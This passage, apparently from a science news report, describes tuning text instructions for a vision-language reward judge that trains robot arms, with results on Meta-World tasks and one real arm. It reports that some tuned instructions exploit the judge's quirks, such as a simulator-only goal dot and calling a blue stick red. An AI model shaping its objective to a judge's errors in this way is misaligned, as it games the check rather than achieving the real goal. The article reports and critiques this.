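The policies nevertheless improved. Across four Meta-World tasks, the tuned instructions raised the success rate by up to 40 percentage points, and for pushing a mug under a coffee machine they did nearly as well as the true reward. RoboCLIP and RoboReward produced no useful policies there. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that RoboReward, which was trained on real-robot data, transfers poorly to simulated images. On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, the tuned instruction did as well as a hand-written success test and about 20 percentage points better than the original instruction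 after 100 attempts. The real-arm result comes from only one task and three training runs.

Some of the instructions would not work elsewhere. The one for the mug requires a small green dot near the machine's spout, which marks the goal in the simulator but would not be there in a real kitchen. Another calls a blue stick red, apparently because the judge tends to misclassify its colour that way. Such details can improve the score on a few demonstrations from one camera, but Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instruction may fail if the view changes before the robot starts to practise.
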